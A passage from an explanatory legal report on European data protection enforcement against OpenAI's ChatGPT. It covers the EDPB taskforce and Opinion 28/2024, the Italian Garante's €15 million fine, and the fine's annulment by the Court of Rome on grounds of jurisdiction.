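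The taskforce could coordinate the national authorities but not take decisions for them. In January 2024 the EDPB specified that the taskforce should exchange information, coordinate public statements about enforcement and quickly identify issues that needed a common approach. The EDPB published the results on 23 May in its *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). By then OpenAI had answered mainly to the Irish authority for three months. The conclusions were preliminary because the national investigations were still open, and the EDPB presented them as a "common denominator" among the authorities, as ThePrint reported. The report made no finding that OpenAI had broken the law.

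#### Legal basis

OpenAI relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis for using both text from the web and what users typed. The taskforce accepted that this might be possible, but only if OpenAI's interest outweighed the effect on the people concerned. Safeguards could tip the balance in OpenAI's favour. For example, a company could avoid collecting certain types of data or using certain sources, and it should have measures to delete or anonymise scraped personal data before training.

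OpenAI told the Garante that it had taken some steps of this kind, leaving out websites with large volumes of personal data and using a Microsoft tool to remove personal information during fine-tuning. But it said it could not remove all personal information in advance. If the taskforce meant that a company must delete every name before training, OpenAI could not comply. The taskforce probably meant something less strict, since it discussed deletion as one of several safeguards to weigh.

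Sensitive data, such as information about health or political views, is a harder problem because the GDPR generally prohibits processing it. One exception covers data that people have clearly made public themselves. Philip Lee, an Irish law firm, explains that a company using this exception must establish that the person intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data public, and that its being on a public website is not enough. The taskforce acknowledged that nobody could realistically check this case by case in a large collection of web text, so in practice companies are left to rely on filters.

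#### Fairness and transparency

On fairness, the taskforce concluded that OpenAI must not shift its legal risks onto users. OpenAI could not, for instance, put a clause in its terms making users responsible for any personal data they type, because anyone who offers a chatbot to the public should expect people to enter such data. OpenAI also had to tell users clearly that it might train on their conversations. The lack of a clear notice had been one of the faults in its March 2023 privacy policy.

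#### Accuracy

The taskforce recognised that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to produce text and not necessarily to give correct facts. But users are likely to take its answers as factually accurate, including answers about people, so the accuracy principle still applies. OpenAI therefore had to warn users that the text might be "biased or made up". The taskforce added that such warnings are useful but not enough to comply with the principle.

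This weakens OpenAI's defence based on its pop-up warnings, but the taskforce did not explain what would be sufficient. It noted that OpenAI suggested erasure when it could not make a correction. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* interpreted this to mean that people could stop ChatGPT from repeating a false statement about them but could not get it corrected, and cited cases in Poland and Austria as support.

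### Opinion 28/2024 on AI models

On 4 September 2024 the Irish authority asked the EDPB for a formal opinion on AI models, because the national authorities still had no common position. The EDPB adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) on 17 December. The opinion is general and does not decide whether OpenAI complied with the law. National authorities must still take "utmost account" of it, and slides from the EDPB secretariat (2025) mention a possible binding decision in specific cases.

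#### When legitimate interest can justify training

The EDPB confirmed that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI models if they pass a three-step test. First, the company's interest must be lawful, clearly defined and real. The EDPB gives the example of developing a chatbot to assist users, so a company like OpenAI should have little trouble meeting this requirement.

The processing must then be necessary. If a company could achieve its purpose with a model that does not involve personal data, it must not use personal data. If it does need some, the amount must be proportionate. OpenAI's argument that a model needs personal information to learn how language works is relevant to this step, but an authority could accept it and still ask whether OpenAI needed so much personal information.

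Finally, the interests and rights of the people whose data the company uses must not outweigh the company's interest. This depends largely on whether those people could reasonably expect the use. An authority should consider whether the data was public, where the company found it, whether the person had any relationship with the company and whether they knew the data was online. Mentioning the use in a privacy policy is not enough to show that people could expect it. The test is hard to meet for training on web text, since most of the people in it had no contact with OpenAI and many wrote or appeared there years before ChatGPT existed.

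A company that seems likely to fail the balancing test can improve its chances with extra safeguards. The EDPB suggests replacing real names with fake ones in the training text, not scraping websites that refuse it, and leaving time between collecting data and training on it so that people can object. It also mentions filters on a chatbot's answers, like the one OpenAI described to the Garante.

Measures that the law already requires do not count as extra safeguards. This limits the credit OpenAI can claim for its objection forms, because anyone relying on legitimate interest must respect people's right to object. The EDPB would count an unconditional opt-out offered before the processing starts, which goes further than the law requires. Non-users had no such opt-out before April 2023.

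#### What happens to a model trained unlawfully

If a company had no valid legal basis for training, the authorities can impose a fine or a temporary limitation like the one the Garante imposed in March 2023. They can also order the company to erase the unlawfully processed part of its training data or, where that is not possible, the whole dataset or even the model. Any such order must be proportionate, and an authority may consider whether the company could fix the problem by retraining.

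Whether the company may keep using the model depends partly on whether the model still contains personal data. The EDPB concluded that training does not always make data anonymous. It considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data by asking it questions, is insignificant. The company must support a claim of anonymity with evidence, such as tests of whether the model can reproduce its training text. OpenAI's argument about tokenisation would therefore not be enough by itself.

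If the model contains personal data and the company that trained it keeps using it, the authorities must judge the effect of the unlawful training case by case. If the company relies on legitimate interest for the later use, the earlier breach counts against it in the balancing test. Italian law may be stricter. The EDPB cites a provision of the Italian data protection code under which nobody may use data processed in breach of the rules, but does not explain how this would apply to a model.

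A company that deploys a model developed by another company must make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. It cannot claim not to have known about a breach that an authority or court has already found. This gives businesses that build on other companies' models a reason to follow cases like the Italian one.

If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the unlawful training should not affect later use. The GDPR still applies to any new personal data that people type in. A developer could therefore train a model unlawfully and keep using it, although the authorities could punish the original breach.

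## November 2024 to March 2026: the €15 million fine and its annulment

The Garante adopted its final decision on ChatGPT, no. 755, on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. It found that OpenAI had broken the GDPR in five ways, fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign.

Ireland's data protection authority had been OpenAI's lead authority since 15 February 2024, so the Garante had to explain why it could still decide the case. It kept the violations it considered complete before that date and referred the ongoing ones to Ireland. All five findings depended on this distinction, which the Court of Rome later rejected.

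### The five violations

OpenAI had reported the leak of 20 March 2023 to the Irish authority on 23 March, but not to the Garante. It said that it was about to open its Irish subsidiary and had assumed in good faith that the Irish authority would pass the report on. The Garante replied that OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time and so had to notify the authority of every country where the leak affected people. OpenAI set up the Irish company on 24 March, the day after it reported the leak.

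Second, the Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had identified a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI produced a data protection impact assessment and an undated assessment of its legitimate interest. After a hearing in April 2024, it confirmed that it had finished the first draft of the undated assessment on 24 February 2023, almost three months after the launch. Its main defence was that the GDPR did not yet apply to it at launch. It also said at the hearing that its privacy policy of November 2022 already named legitimate interest as the basis for improving the service. That policy could have been its best evidence, but the Garante discussed only the policy of March 2023, which it considered too late and too vague.

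OpenAI defended the information it gave the public by pointing to its privacy policy, a pop-up, two help articles and its research publications. The Garante held that the required information must be in the privacy policy and that other material can only supplement it. It also found OpenAI's defence contradictory, because the company said that ChatGPT's popularity had surprised it, yet expected ordinary people to have read its specialist papers before then.

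One weakness in this finding is that the Garante, as in its 2023 order, relied on Article 13 even for non-users, although Article 14 covers data obtained from elsewhere. Article 14 makes an exception where informing everyone would take disproportionate effort, and OpenAI cited the paragraph containing this exception in its appeal.

OpenAI provided ChatGPT under a contract with each user, and its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, partly to make that contract valid. The Garante reasoned that OpenAI could not show that a teenager's contract was valid, because it checked neither age nor permission at sign-up. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT was not aimed at children and that no law required age verification. The Garante answered that the lack of a common European standard did not excuse having no check at all.

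Finally, the Garante found that OpenAI had disobeyed the order to run an information campaign in May 2023. OpenAI blamed the short deadline, the need to find a budget and its small staff, and said that at worst it had misread the order. The Garante rejected these explanations because OpenAI had not agreed the campaign's content with it and the campaign was too brief to reach the general public, especially non-users, whom OpenAI had not informed in any other way.

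The clause that imposes the fine appears to cite the wrong article of the GDPR. It cites Article 32, on security, which the Garante had never accused OpenAI of violating, and omits Article 33, on reporting data breaches.

### What the Garante did not find

The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interest can justify training on personal data. It treated that question as a continuing matter and left it to Ireland. A company can fail to prove that it chose a legal basis in time even if the basis is sound. Some summaries suggest instead that OpenAI had no right to use the data. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) describes the violation as training ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis", and Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) uses similar words.

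The Garante also did not find that ChatGPT's false statements about people broke the accuracy principle. OpenAI had argued that no language model can be completely accurate, and cited a November 2023 study in which its models made things up less often than their main competitors. The Garante considered the problem far from solved but still developing, and referred the matter to Ireland's data protection authority.

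It dropped the charge on children's consent under Article 8 because it accepted that OpenAI relied on a contract with its users instead of consent.

### How the Garante arrived at €15 million

For the most serious violations, the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. OpenAI's turnover in 2023 was about €948 million, so the limit was about €38 million.

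The Garante treated the failings on legal basis, information and age checks as one course of conduct because they concerned closely connected processing. Under Article 83(3), the fine for linked violations cannot exceed the maximum for the most serious of them, which here was the lack of information. The Garante counted the leak and the campaign separately.

| Violation | When the Garante considered it complete | Gravity | Fine |
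|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis, information and age checks | 30 November 2022 | High | €9,000,000 |
| Failure to report the leak to the Garante | 23 March 2023 | Low | €320,000 |
| Failure to run the campaign as ordered | 15 May 2023 | High | €5,680,000 |

The Garante rated the linked violations as serious largely because of their scale. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly active users in Italy in March 2023, and its training text could contain information about almost anyone in the country. That text probably also included sensitive data and data about children. The leak, by contrast, affected few people in Italy, and OpenAI had dealt with it quickly.

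OpenAI asked the Garante to take into account that the violations had lasted only from November 2022 to March 2023. The Garante refused because its own order had ended them. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with its claim that the same violations were complete on 30 November 2022. Violations that lasted four months until an order stopped them seem to be continuing ones, and OpenAI argued on appeal that the Garante's account supported this view.

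The part of the fine for the campaign was more than a third of the total and almost 18 times the part for the leak. The Garante justified the campaign's high rating by pointing out that ChatGPT's return to Italy had depended on the order, but ChatGPT had returned before the campaign was due.

OpenAI also objected that the Garante had not shown the company was at fault. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that authorities may fine only intentional or negligent violations. The Garante found OpenAI seriously negligent for launching a worldwide service without taking even minimum steps to comply. The Garante was right to address negligence in detail. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon because the regulator had not assessed negligence, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026).

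The Garante reduced the fine to reflect OpenAI's improved privacy information, its age gate and its measures to limit personal data in training. The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary considers OpenAI's violations difficult to contest, but still questions whether €15 million was proportionate. It notes that the fine for Clearview AI, a company known for mass biometric surveillance, was not much higher, at €20 million.

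### The new campaign and OpenAI's reply

The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a new campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. The campaign had to explain how ChatGPT works, how OpenAI collects data for training, and how users and non-users can object or ask for erasure. It had to run for at least six months, whereas the Garante had set no minimum length in 2023. OpenAI had 60 days to submit a plan, and the Garante had to approve the content.

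OpenAI told the press that the fine was disproportionate and nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. The Garante blacked out the Italian revenue in the published decision, so readers cannot use it to check the comparison. The GDPR ties the maximum fine to worldwide rather than national turnover. OpenAI could have settled the case by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it appealed to the Court of Rome.

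### The suspension and the judgment

The appeal automatically suspended the campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full €15 million. OpenAI deposited one on 22 May.

Judge Damiana Colla annulled decision no. 755 on 18 March 2026, and the full reasons became public on 28 May. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), lists ten grounds of appeal. The judge accepted the first, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority, and did not examine the other nine.

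The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company acquires an EU establishment while a national authority is already investigating it. The judge therefore relied on Opinion 8/2019, which the EDPB had issued at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. The opinion is not binding, but the judge treated it as an authoritative guide.

In that opinion, the EDPB concluded that when a company from outside Europe creates an establishment there during an investigation, it benefits from the one-stop-shop and its pending cases move to the new lead authority. This applies only until an authority issues a final decision.

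Under this rule, the judge found that the Garante should have handed over the whole case as soon as the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had lawfully opened penalty proceedings on 26 January, but it had not yet issued a final decision.

#### Why the judge rejected the Garante's distinction

The Garante argued that the opinion applied only to continuing violations, citing a paragraph in which the EDPB had written that the question arises "mainly" with such violations. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". The EDPB had also written there that, for an establishment to change, the violations must take place over a certain period. The judge read this to mean that such changes are more likely to affect cases about continuing violations, but can also affect pending cases about completed ones.

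Another objection to the Garante's approach was practical: an authority would have to decide whether a violation was continuing before anyone knew which authority could hear the case. Whether a violation is continuing is often disputed, as the Garante's own treatment of the four months after the launch shows. A single investigation could also be split between two countries, as the OpenAI investigation was.

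The Garante also argued that the rules in force at the time of the violations should apply. The judge answered that the rules had not changed, but the facts had, because OpenAI now had an establishment in Ireland.

Some of the judge's supporting arguments are less convincing. The judge noted that other authorities had passed their OpenAI cases to Ireland, but this does not prove they had to. The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce had written in May 2024 that authorities should transfer pending cases about continuing violations, which gives the Garante's reading a little support. The judge also cited two Italian rulings that linked the Garante's powers to a company or permanent office in Italy. Taken literally, those rulings would have prevented the Garante from opening the case in January 2024, which the judge accepted as lawful.

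The judge released OpenAI's guarantee and left each side to pay its own legal costs because the issues were new. The judge did not examine the other grounds, which included whether the GDPR applied to OpenAI from the day of the launch, whether each of the five findings was correct, and whether the fine was too high. OpenAI had challenged only decision no. 755, so the March 2023 block was not under review. When the Garante imposed the block, there was no lead authority to which it could have sent the case.

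### Did the ruling leave OpenAI's launch beyond anyone's reach?

Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer, argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the judge took the case from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it over. In their view, a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in the EU, and OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT. The clearest example is the leak, which OpenAI had to report before its Irish company existed. OpenAI's failure to report it would go unpunished if neither the Garante nor the Irish authority could act.

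Christakis and Monga fear that other companies could benefit in the same way. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company without an EU establishment. Christakis and Monga argue that if an authority recognised an EU establishment for DeepSeek a month before a fine, that fine and all the other pending cases would collapse. They suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle the question.

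There is little evidence that OpenAI moved to Ireland to avoid the fine, although PPC Land treats the ruling as a guide to avoiding fines. OpenAI set up its Irish company six days before the block. Its new privacy policy, dated 15 December 2023, was due to take effect on 15 February 2024, the day the Irish company took over OpenAI's European users. OpenAI therefore seems to have planned the change before the Garante brought charges on 26 January, but the investigation was already open by then.

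*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an analysis by the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, defends the ruling on the grounds that the date of a final decision is easier to establish than the nature of a violation, so companies and authorities can tell who is in charge. The firm writes that Ireland will "presumably" examine the alleged violations, in which case the ruling only moves them to another authority.

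The legal texts partly support both sides. The EDPB wrote that any pending case moves to the lead authority, which supports the judge's position. But the GDPR defines cross-border processing as processing connected with the activities of an establishment in the EU. It is doubtful that this covers the launch of ChatGPT, when OpenAI had no such establishment. The judge quoted the definition without discussing this problem. The Garante could not easily raise the problem because it had itself classified the processing as cross-border.

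The EDPB chose the final decision as the cut-off partly to avoid cases that no authority considers its responsibility. If Ireland decides that it cannot deal with the launch, the ruling will have led to such a case. If Ireland does deal with it, most of the critics' argument will no longer apply.

*OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), by the American law firm Wilson Sonsini, presents the judgment as a success for the firm's client. OpenAI escaped the fine and the campaign, but the court did not rule that the company had complied with the GDPR.

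### The possible appeal and the Irish file

The Garante could challenge the judgment before the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court. In March 2026 it had not decided whether to appeal because it was still waiting for the judge's reasons. In June, PPC Land reported that an appeal was still possible. It is unclear whether the Garante has since filed one.

It is also unclear what the Irish authority has done with the file. In decision no. 755, the Garante ordered the transfer of its documents on legitimate interest and accuracy. The judge held that the Garante should have transferred the entire case in February 2024, but did not order it to do so now. By 19 March 2026, no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum commentary. The commentary also recounts that, soon after the Italian fine, a representative of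 one authority said its own decision on OpenAI was ready.

Ireland's record makes the outcome hard to predict. The privacy group noyb says the Irish authority has collected only 0.6% of the fines it has announced against large companies. But the authority has also obtained results without fines. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause AI training on European users' public posts, and the pause lasted almost a year. In August 2024 it went to court over the use of posts on X to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

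### The Garante's later chatbot cases

The Garante has continued to act against other chatbots. In January 2025 it blocked DeepSeek, and the block was still in force in March 2026. It fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025. Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reports that the Garante has also fined Character Technologies, the company behind the companion chatbot Character.AI, €158,000 for failings in data protection and the protection of minors. The Rome judgment does not prevent the Garante from acting against companies without an EU establishment. But under the judge's reasoning, it would have to hand over a cross-border case if the company acquired an establishment in another EU country before the final decision.
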